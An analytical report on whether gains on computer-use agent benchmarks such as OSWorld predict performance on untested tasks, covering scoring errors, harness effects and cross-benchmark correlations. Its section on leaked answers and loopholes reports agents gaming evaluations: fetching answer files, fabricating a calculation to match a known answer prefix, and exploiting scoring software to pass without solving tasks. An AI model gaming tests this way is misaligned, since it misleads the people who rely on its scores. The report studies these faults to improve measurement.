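# Whether gains on computer-use benchmarks predict performance on untested kinds of task

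## What do computer-use benchmarks test, and what is a prediction beyond them?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. The surrounding software, which researchers call the harness, shows the model the screen, passes on its actions and limits how many steps it may take. A user might ask an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, change a browser setting or look up a flight. The agent does most of this work through the windows, buttons and menus of the graphical user interface (GUI), rather than through typed commands.

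Developers and academic groups compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding success. On OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark, the top score rose from about 12% in 2024 to about 86% in August 2026. Whether a rise like that is evidence of improvement on computer tasks outside the benchmark depends on what the benchmark contains and what the forecaster is predicting.

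### One task from start to finish

The tasks in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) run on a real operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can return to a saved state. In one task, the user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The user doesn't mention cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser, so the agent has to work out what the user means.

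The harness restores the saved virtual machine, opens whatever the task needs, and sends the model the instruction with a screenshot. The model replies with a short piece of code, such as a click at a given pixel. The virtual machine runs the code, and the harness sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the 2024 experiments). A script then fetches the browser's cookie data and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

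Xie and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, with a set of states *S*, a set of observations, a set of actions *A*, a rule *S* × *A* → *S* for how each action changes the machine, and a reward between 0 and 1. "Partially observable" means that the model sees the screen but not the whole state of the machine. The agent receives the reward only at the end, so one that deletes the cookies in four clicks scores the same as one that needs fourteen. Xie and colleagues concede that their scripts do little to check for needless damage along the way.

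A binary score is the share of tasks an agent completes in full, and a partial score is the average share of checkpoints it meets. The choice between them can change the result considerably. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used AI judges to check them. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 75.7% by that method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

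### What is in the benchmarks

OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, plus 43 Windows tasks for side analyses. Xie and colleagues took many of the tasks from software tutorials and help sources, such as forums, how-to sites and video courses. They devised many of the multi-program tasks themselves and borrowed 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. The tasks cover basic system tools and eight programs (a browser, an email client, a media player, a code editor, an image editor and three office programs). Of the 369 tasks, 101 involve several programs. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns credit on those by declaring failure.

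The human baseline comes from computer science students who had never used the software. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds. On tasks that took more than three minutes, they succeeded about half the time. An agent that scores above 72% has therefore outperformed capable newcomers, which is easier than outperforming people who use the software for work, such as an accountant using a spreadsheet.

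In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. About ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems, mostly by changing the checking scripts rather than the tasks (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). XLANG Lab also began running other groups' agents itself. It kept the human figure from the original study, so that figure describes performance on the uncorrected tasks. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover 361 tasks (XLANG Lab, *OSWorld* home page). Benchmarks of this kind still contain errors. Qian audited 150 failed runs from five of them and found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026).

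Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites instead of a sealed machine. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 tasks on 136 sites: 167 from an older dataset called Mind2Web, 24 rewritten from Mind2Web tasks, 34 from a related dataset, and 75 new ones. A typical task is to find dermatologists within ten miles of a given postcode who accept a particular insurance plan. Because the right answer changes from week to week, two people judged each run from its screenshots and action log, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also built WebJudge, an AI judge that agreed with the human judges about 85% of the time. They grade difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator needed, but they report no human success rate to compare agents' scores with.

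### The rise from 12% to 86%

In 2024, the best agent on OSWorld scored 12.24% using a text listing of the elements on the screen. The best agent using only screenshots scored 5.80%. By July 2025, the highest score in XLANG Lab's own runs was 60.76%, from CoAct-1, an agentic framework (software that arranges one or more models into a workflow). Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l’uomo nei task desktop* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline in March 2026 with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

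Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% for August 2026, using only the GUI. An agent system leads the full board at 90.2%. The 86.0% deserves some caution because it comes from a single run and Yutori is a vendor that copies the numbers from XLANG Lab's workbook. Steel.dev, another site that collects scores, lists similar results reported by the developers themselves, with 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and 85.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

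These figures are not fully comparable, because XLANG Lab corrected the tasks partway through and the 86.0% run had a limit of 100 steps, not 15. In XLANG Lab's tests, OpenAI's o3 went from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it was allowed. The harness also affects scores. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic replaced a score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview with 85.4% after revising its harness. A difference of about six points is enough to reorder the top of a leaderboard, but it is small compared with the overall rise of more than 70 points.

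Scores on the live web seem to have risen similarly. OpenAI's Operator led the first Online-Mind2Web tests with 61.3%, and in August 2026 Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* page listed a top score of 97.7%, as judged by human evaluators. Between those two results, other testers reported much lower scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 runs reached 42.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% under one harness and 36.7% under another.

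### Level, ranking and gain

People might try to use these scores to forecast three different things about tasks the benchmark leaves out, and they often confuse the three. The first is level, the share of the new tasks that an agent will complete. The second is ranking, or which of two agents will do better. The third is gain, or how much a newer agent will improve on an older one.

An agent scores *b* on the benchmark and *t* on the untested task. In their simplest forms, the level forecast is *t* = *b*, the ranking forecast is that the agent with the higher *b* also has the higher *t*, and the gain forecast is *t*(new) − *t*(old) = *b*(new) − *b*(old), where old and new are versions of the same agent. The invented numbers below are for two versions of agent A and a rival, B. Exactly one forecast comes true for each untested task.

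| | Old A | New A | B | Level of new A | New A against B | Gain from old A to new A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 80% | 70% | forecast: 80% | forecast: A ahead | forecast: 30 points |
| Task X | 75% | 80% | 85% | 80%, holds | B ahead, fails | 5 points, fails |
| Task Y | 5% | 15% | 10% | 15%, fails | A ahead, holds | 10 points, fails |
| Task Z | 10% | 40% | 55% | 40%, fails | B ahead, fails | 30 points, holds |

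The forecasts are partly dependent on one another. If *t* = *b* held exactly for every agent, the forecasts of rankings and gains would also be correct. But correct rankings and gains don't guarantee correct levels. If every agent scored exactly 40 points lower on the new task, all the rankings and gains would be right and every level would be wrong. A level forecast that is only roughly right also doesn't help to rank agents with close scores, because an error of two points can reverse the order of agents at 85.0% and 86.1%.

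Real scores can also differ widely between benchmarks. Operator and an open-source agent called Browser Use had both claimed close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark with 15 live sites. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges gave Operator 61.3% and Browser Use 30.0%. The level forecast was far too high for both agents, and Operator scored about twice as high as Browser Use even though their WebVoyager scores had been similar. Faulty scoring explains part of the discrepancy, since Browser Use's developers had relied on WebVoyager's automatic judge, which often accepted answers that the agent had made up. WebVoyager's easier tasks explain another part. Xue and colleagues wrote a crude agent that ran one Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

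Changing the harness can change how models rank, even on the same tasks. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes results on MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. With only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, GPT-5.4 led at 58.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.2%. With OpenClaw, a harness that supplies ready-made recipes for common chores, Claude scored 73.7% and overtook GPT-5.4. But on tasks without a matching recipe, most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it. If Claude was one of them, a forecast based on its overall gain would have predicted an improvement on those tasks when its performance actually fell. A forecast of a model's performance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

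### How far away the new task is

How much the new task differs from the tested ones also matters. A task family is a group of tasks that make similar demands, such as spreadsheet editing. The most similar new task is another instance of a family the benchmark already covers, such as deleting a different shop's cookies. A less similar one is the same sort of job in a new application or on a new website, such as clearing cookies in a browser that OSWorld does not include. The least similar is an untested task type, which is a family from which the benchmark contains no tasks.

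Early agents struggled even with tasks a very short distance from the ones they were tested on. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which a 2024 agent did fairly well, then moved the window, shrank it, or cluttered the screen with other programs. They report that success dropped by 60% to 80%. They also report a correlation of 0.7 between an agent's results on Ubuntu and on Windows, and infer that lessons from one system carry over to the other. The evidence for this is weak, because the agent succeeded on only 4.88% of the Ubuntu tasks and 2.55% of the Windows ones, which in a set of 43 is one or two tasks. Current agents are so much stronger that we can learn little about them from either result, but both show that distance needs to be measured and that a familiar-looking task can be further away than it seems.

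Deciding what counts as a new type of task also takes judgment. OSWorld allows agents to drag the mouse, and Xue and colleagues show Operator failing to set a time slider on a flight-tracking site. A puzzle in which the user drags a piece into a gap involves the same movement, but the need to judge by sight where the piece belongs may be new. It seems best to describe a task by the demands it makes and to check which of them the benchmark covers.

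### Validity and transfer

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. One OSWorld task tells the agent to use the image editor GIMP to cut a section out of a video. A 2024 agent cut the video with a typed command instead. If a script accepts the resulting file, the agent's score for skill with graphical programs rises even though it did not use GIMP.

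Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a result on something else. A test can have predictive validity even if it measures the wrong thing. For example, if stronger models do better at nearly everything, a flawed desktop test may still predict scores on a web test quite well.

Transfer is improvement on one task family *caused* by learning another, which is a stronger claim than predictive validity. If a developer trains each new model separately on spreadsheets and on web forms, both scores will rise together and either will predict the other, even if neither kind of training helps with the other kind of task. In that case, the prediction works only while the developer keeps training on both, and a task type that no developer trains on never meets this condition.

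### Why CAPTCHAs are the test case

A CAPTCHA is a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for automated programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. CAPTCHAs are one part of bot detection, which covers any system that uses puzzles, behaviour or device signals to decide whether a visitor is automated. An agent sees CAPTCHAs on the same screen as ordinary web tasks and uses the same mouse for both, so its benchmark score seems like it should help predict how well it solves them.

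Yet ordinary benchmarks seldom test whether agents can handle CAPTCHAs. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on CAPTCHA-protected sites when they built Online-Mind2Web. XLANG Lab treated CAPTCHAs and blocked pages as faults in the test environment, and swapped some heavily protected sites for similar ones. Both choices are sensible if the aim is to measure navigation or office work, because an agent that can't get into a rental site can't be tested on comparing cars there. But the resulting scores provide almost no direct evidence of how well agents handle CAPTCHAs.

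Another reason to doubt that the scores carry over to untested kinds of task is that human performance was a poor guide to the best agent's performance in the original OSWorld study. People succeeded on between 70% and 75% of tasks in every category, while the agent's success rate ranged from 3% on tasks that cross several programs to 27% on professional software. CAPTCHA designers look for the tasks where people and programs differ most.

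## How much of a rise in score is a rise in ability?

OSWorld scores rose by more than 70 points in about two years. Better agents are the obvious explanation, but scores can also rise because agents find ways to avoid the graphical interface or because the benchmark's maintainers repair tasks that nobody could pass. A forecaster needs to know how much these other causes could have contributed before extending the trend to an untested type of task.

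### Tasks that need little clicking

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld task by task. One reviewer sorted all 361 tasks into categories and a second checked a random sample. The review was written when the best score was almost 70%, and later repairs to the benchmark may have removed some of the problems it describes.

They estimate that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In one of these, the user asks for help force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. They estimate that in a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, one user wants every blank cell in a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can look at the screen to see which file is open,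 then write a script that edits the file. The agent gets full credit because OSWorld checks only the end result.

An agent without coding tools can still use code instead of working through the graphical interface. Epoch noticed that some models without such tools downloaded packages for editing spreadsheets. A "GUI only" label on a leaderboard therefore describes the controls that the harness provides, and the agent may still have used them to type commands in a terminal.

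The possible effect on the score is easy to work out. Let *c* be an agent's success rate on the 45% of tasks that commands or scripts can largely handle, and *g* its success rate on the other 55%. Its benchmark score is then

*b* = 0.45*c* + 0.55*g*.

If *g* stayed the same, raising *c* from 0% to 100% would raise the score by 45 points with little improvement in GUI use, and raising *c* by about 67 points would raise the score by 30. A 30-point rise therefore does not by itself show that an agent has become better at using GUIs.

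The 45 points are an upper limit and a poor estimate. An agent could gain all of them only if it started out failing every task in both groups. An agent that already solves half of the tasks in each group can gain at most 22.5 points this way. Epoch also counted the tasks on which scripts could replace clicking, but did not measure how often agents used scripts instead. An agent that scripts a spreadsheet edit may still need the screen to find out what the user is referring to.

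The same equation gives a minimum for the improvement in GUI use. The score rose 74 points in total, from 12% to 86%. If scripts and commands contributed the maximum of 45 points, the remaining 29 came from the other 55% of tasks, so *g* rose by at least 53 points (29 ÷ 0.55). This assumes that the tasks stayed the same throughout, but they changed.

### Repairs, errors and ambiguous instructions

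Epoch judges that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, which it considers a normal rate for an AI benchmark. Some errors make a task too hard, as when a user asks for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th" but the checking script requires both times to be set to noon, which the user never mentioned. Other errors make a task too easy. In one task, a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big, and the script accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an unreadable 10%. About 10% of tasks also depend on live data from the internet, so their difficulty can change when the websites change.

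The maintainers have kept changing the tasks too. Epoch says the July 2025 correction altered most instructions and checking scripts, although XLANG Lab says it edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch counts changes to another 10% of the instructions since then. A repair that makes an impossible task possible can raise the score of an agent that has not improved. XLANG Lab gives the example of a request to customise a code editor's background, which it had labelled impossible until agents did it by installing an extension.

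Many of the remaining instructions are ambiguous. In one task, the user wants "the first textbox" on a slide aligned to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch's reviewers disagreed about whether this task was fair. They were surprised by how often guessing the user's meaning seemed to be the hardest part of a task.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the checking scripts tested for, while trying not to give away how to do the task. The average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Clearer wording alone therefore raised the same models' scores by 2.9 to 10.5 points. Guessing what people mean is useful in an assistant,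 but an agent that gets better at it won't necessarily do better on a new task with clear instructions.

### Wrong verdicts

Checking scripts can also reject work that the agent did correctly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), by Zihan Dong and seven co-authors, gives the most direct evidence of how often this happens. It audits 150 failed runs: 57 by three agents on OSWorld-Verified and 93 from an existing collection of web-agent runs. The researchers chose the runs at random, while spreading them across agents or types of application.

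Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, each labelled every run from its complete record, including screenshots, without seeing the other's labels. Two groups of people then labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, also without seeing anyone else's labels. The researchers used the human labels for those 104 runs, with a majority vote where the groups differed, and the models' shared label for the other 46.

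By this method, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had completed the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken. The rates varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failed runs audited | Agent had succeeded | Task broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
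| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business administration software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions answered on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena's scripts rejected correct answers because their wording did not match the expected text. AssistantBench's broken tasks involved dead search engines and pages blocked by CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

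The rates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark had so few runs. The judges also found the runs difficult to label. On the 104 runs they all labelled, the share each judge considered wrongly scored ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

The OSWorld figures allow a simple correction. If a share *f* of an agent's failures were really successes, its corrected score is

*b*′ = *b* + *f*(1 − *b*).

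Eight of the 57 OSWorld runs scored as failures were really successes, so *f* is about 14%. An agent with a reported score of 75% failed 25% of the tasks. Counting 14% of those failures as successes adds 3.5 points, for a corrected score of 78.5%. Because *f* comes from only 57 runs, its 95% interval is about 7% to 25%, and the corrected score could be from about 77% to 81%.

The correction raises every score but makes gains smaller, because a weaker agent has more failures to reclassify. If *f*, the share of failures reclassified as successes, is 14% for both versions of an agent, a rise from 50% to 80% becomes a rise from 57% to 82.8%, or about 26 points instead of 30.

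However, the researchers audited only failures, not passes, and the zoom task shows that OSWorld can give credit too easily. If about one in 21 passes by the agent at 75% were undeserved, that would cancel the 3.5-point correction. The audit therefore can't show whether OSWorld scores are too low overall.

The 122 genuine failures give some idea of what the agents were bad at. The largest group of causes (39.3%) was failing to check results or react to them. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times though the page kept showing that there were none. Planning errors, including misread instructions, accounted for 35.2%. Only 13.9% came from carrying out an action badly, such as clicking in the wrong place. The AI judges agreed only moderately on these causes, so the exact split is uncertain. But if later agents improved by fixing their most common failures, much of the gain would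 be in planning and checking, so forecasters shouldn't treat an OSWorld score as mainly a measure of mouse control.

### Leaked answers and loopholes

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers leak to the model being tested. The familiar kind happens in training, when a developer collects text from the internet that includes the benchmark. An agent with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the benchmark was published after the model finished training.

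OSWorld's virtual machines are connected to the internet, and XLANG Lab keeps the files that represent correct results on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data. An agent could in principle download the finished file and submit it instead of doing the task. Epoch raises this possibility and rates the contamination risk as medium, but says it knows of no case in which an agent did so.

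The clearer evidence comes from coding and command-line benchmarks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two of its own models, says that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to cheating, either because solutions remained in the files given to the agent or because the agent could find them by web search. The developer removed the leaked files and found no significant cheating in its own runs, but reports evidence of cheating on public leaderboards. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that knew the first six characters of the right answer, invented a calculation whose output began with them, and received credit.

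Agents can also pass tasks without completing them by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring software. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Because they designed their auditing system to look for such weaknesses, the result shows that the scores could be exploited, but not how often ordinary agents exploited them. They also repaired OSWorld and WebArena within three rounds of patching.

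There is good evidence that agents could cheat on OSWorld but little evidence that they do, so subtracting points for cheating would be wrong. But it would be unwise to assume that cheating will continue to add nothing to scores, since an agent that is better at searching the web is also better at finding an answer file.

### Harness, steps and repeated attempts

Much larger differences come from the software around the model. In XLANG Lab's July 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23.0% on its own. XLANG Lab recorded 56.0% for the same model inside Agent S2.5, a framework that divides up the work of operating the computer.

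*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap on a set of web tasks. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 in several agent frameworks, allowed ten steps per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 solved 85.6% of the tasks in the Self-Operating Computer framework and 31.3% in the framework released with the WebVoyager benchmark.

Scores differ less between competitive harnesses. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks contributed by professionals, changing the harness moved the pass rate by 4.9 to 7.2 points, about a third of the spread between models (cited in *Veritas*; Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). That difference is still enough to mislead someone who compares two developers' results, or an old model in its old harness with a new model in a new one.

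The score also depends on how attempts are counted. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task, using Agent S3, a later version of the same framework. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. If a developer reports the best of several attempts, a user who gets only one attempt should expect a lower success rate, even on the same tasks.

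Users can benefit from a better harness just as they would from a better model. But the gain from a better harness, such as the gain from ready-made recipes on MacAgentBench, may not carry over to other tasks.

### Small changes to the screen or the wording

An agent that has learned general skills should cope when a window moves or a notification appears. In the original 2024 OSWorld study, such changes cut agents' success on a small set of tasks by 60% to 80%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues later tested newer models with cosmetic changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, GPT-5 fell from 57.6% to 56.1%, and Kimi 2.5 rose slightly. Their changes differed from OSWorld's, so we can't compare the sizes of the drops directly. Claude also became less consistent, as the share of tasks it solved in all three runs dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

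More disruptive changes have larger effects. Wu and colleagues built clean and noisy versions of 207 web and mobile tasks, with noise that included pop-ups, loading delays and misleading labels. All seven agents they tested succeeded less often with noise. Among the five desktop and web agents, the drop was between 13.8% and 42.9% of the clean score. Changes in timing caused the largest average drop (35.3%) and changes in appearance the smallest (16.0%). The two mobile agents both scored 40.0% on clean screens, but with noise one scored 25.7% and the other 8.6%.

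The ten-step limit may exaggerate some of these drops, because closing a pop-up uses a step. But it can't fully explain them, since people completed a sample of the noisy tasks within the same limit. Other studies of phone agents also found drops. *AndroidReality* (2026) reports losses of 13 to 36 points under realistic disturbances, and *D-GARA* (2025), which used older models, reports that interruptions reduced success by more than 17.5% on average.

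Wording can matter even when the agent has to make only one click. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to click on targets in web pages. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction gave the target's position ("the button above 'Email'") instead of its name, and by 3 to 8 points when the page was zoomed out to 70%. One of the models had scored 89.7% on a standard clicking test in which instructions name their targets. The strongest current models may do much better, but the experiment shows that a model can score high on a test and still have a weakness the test doesn't measure.

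### The case that much of the rise is real

Epoch criticizes OSWorld but says it is fair to attribute much of the rise to better computer use. The scores support this, because 29 points of the rise would remain even if scripts and commands contributed as much as they possibly could. Task repairs and larger step limits might account for some of those points, but weak agents seem to have gained little from either. XLANG Lab quotes a score of only about 5% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, alongside the July 2025 results, though it does not say whether it reran that model on the corrected tasks.

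Some of the faults made agents look worse than they were, such as the wrong verdicts in the audit of failed runs. Using a terminal is also computer use, and a user who wants blank cells filled in probably doesn't care whether the agent clicked or wrote a script. It seems most likely that agents have become much better at OSWorld's kind of work, and that the score exaggerates how much of the improvement is in skill with graphical interfaces.

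### What the faults do to a prediction

The kind of scoring fault matters to a forecaster as well as its size. Random errors make a benchmark less informative without favouring any agent. Suppose a checking script gives the wrong verdict on 10% of tasks, regardless of whether the agent succeeded. A true success then has a 90% chance of being scored as a success, and a true failure has a 10% chance, so a real gain of 30 points shows up as 24. Chance may also reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores. A forecaster who knows the error rate can correct for the shrinkage, and repeated runs or more tasks reduce the effect of chance.

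If the maintainers fix a benchmark task between two tests, the newer agent's score includes the effect of the fix. That score may be accurate, while the apparent improvement over the older agent is too large. Running both agents on the same version of the benchmark, in the same harness and with the same number of steps, removes the problem.

A forecast based on a benchmark score will be too high if the agent gained points through a shortcut that does not work on the new task. Suppose an agent scores 50% both on the OSWorld tasks that a script can solve and on those that need the GUI. Its next version solves all of the scriptable tasks and 60% of the GUI tasks, which raises its total score from 50% to 78%. The new task is one that scripts cannot help with, such as a puzzle solved by dragging pieces on a web page. Even if the agent does as well on the puzzle as on OSWorld's GUI tasks, which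 is a generous assumption, it will score 60%. A forecaster who relied on the total score would predict 78%, a gain of 28 points instead of 10. A rival that scores 70% on both groups of tasks would rank lower on the benchmark despite doing better on the puzzle. Running the benchmark again would measure the 78% more precisely but would not remove the bias. To remove it, the forecaster has to score the GUI tasks separately and base the prediction on them.

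## Do gains on one kind of task bring gains on others?

A score for GUI tasks alone still covers only the tasks in the benchmark. To predict performance on an untested kind of task from it, a forecaster has to assume that gains on the tested tasks come with gains on the untested kind. Researchers have tested that assumption by comparing many models' scores across many benchmarks, and by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another.

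### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but its summary makes clear that agreement is higher within categories.)

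On these figures, a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. But Epoch warns that correlations come out higher when the models' release dates are far apart. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a developer releases three models a year for three years. Each year's models beat all the earlier ones on two tests, X and Y, but within each year the order on Y is the reverse of the order on X. For *n* models, the correlation is

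ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Each year, the best and worst models on X swap places on Y, which adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the sum. Over three years the sum is 24, so ρ = 1 − 144/720 = 0.8. That is higher than Epoch's median, yet a buyer who picked this year's best model on X would get this year's worst model on Y.

Real benchmarks differ in this way too. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A 2019 model ranks below a 2025 model on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models from December 2024 onwards, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

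Some of the correlations also rest on very few models, since Epoch required only five in common for each pair of benchmarks. Five models can finish in 120 orders, 14 of which give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two unrelated tests would correlate this strongly about 12% of the time.

A high rank correlation between two tests is good evidence that a much newer model will beat an old one on both. It is weaker evidence about which of two current models is better, and it does not measure the size of a gain.

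### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis can reveal patterns across all the benchmarks at once. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, with the weights chosen so that the totals capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If scores on all the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, the first total would capture all the variation.

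In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. All its weights were positive, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on the benchmarks generally. The twelve largest weights ranged from 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, down to 0.19. OSWorld is not among those twelve benchmarks, which suggests that its scores follow the general pattern less closely than those of the main science and coding tests.

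The second component was much smaller, and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with the components that random data of the same shape would produce. OSWorld (0.35) and other tests of agents, such as OSUniverse (0.37), had positive weights. Two visual tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), had negative weights, as did a set of very hard mathematics problems (−0.26). Models that did better on OSWorld than their general level would suggest therefore tended to do worse than expected on the visual tests. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch's author called it "Claudiness".

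This pattern is only a mild reason for caution about predicting performance on visual puzzles from OSWorld scores. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. These estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they may make those patterns look stronger than they are.

### Two explanations for the same scores

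Epoch's author offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all these abilities and developers work on them at the same time.

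The invented scores below are for three yearly releases of a model. Its developer trains it for tests X and Y but never for task Z.

| | Test X (trained) | Test Y (trained) | Task Z (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 40%, 60% |
| Separate abilities | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 40%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 20% |

Both rows have the same scores on X and Y, so analyzing those scores cannot show which explanation is right. The rows differ only in their scores on Z, which the forecaster wants to predict. Adding benchmarks would not help if developers also trained for those.

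Epoch's author suggests looking for a task like Z, an unusual test that has not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. But he says outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. He adds that the tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so a collection of well-known tests could make abilities look more separate than they are.

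The history of AI has examples of both narrow and broad gains. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Language models trained to predict the next word in web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch's author leans slightly towards the view that abilities improve separately, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, though he allows that this training might also help with other work.

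### Training on websites, testing on desktops and phones

A training experiment can tell the explanations apart, because the researchers choose what the model practises. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance, 2025) describes one. ByteDance first taught its agent from examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the choices that led to success. Most of the agent's practice with graphical interfaces at this stage took place in a web browser. Some tasks involved finding an obscure fact by reading web pages, and others involved using the functions of 690 websites.

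| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% | 4.5 points | 28% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% | 4.5 points | 8% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% | 8.7 points | 25% |

Scores rose by the same number of points on desktop and web tasks, and by more on phone tasks. The web score had less room to rise, and the last column adjusts for this. By that measure, the desktop gain was much smaller than the other two.

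The experiment doesn't fully support ByteDance's claim that agents can perform reliably in "previously unseen environments". The agent had already learned from desktop and phone examples before the browser practice began, and the previous version scored 42.5% on OSWorld and 64.2% on AndroidWorld. Browser practice may have improved skills the agent already had on those devices. ByteDance also made the final model by combining several versions that had each practised different tasks, including games and command-line work. We can't tell how much of the desktop gain came from the browser practice.

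In a smaller, controlled comparison from the same report, ByteDance trained one model to look up information using only the GUI, and another to do so either through the GUI alone or with additional software tools. The second model got half as much GUI-only practice, yet it did better on GUI-only tasks. Practice with the additional tools helped the model use the GUI alone, at least when the task was still to look up information.

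Gains can be uneven even on tasks a model has practised. After ByteDance trained an agent with reinforcement learning on 15 browser games, the agent's average rose from 44.3% to 59.8% of the human score, but its scores on three of the games fell. ByteDance also tested the agent on six games from an outside benchmark, one of which, 2048, was among the 15. It gives no scores on these six from before the training, so the results don't show whether training on some games improved performance on others.

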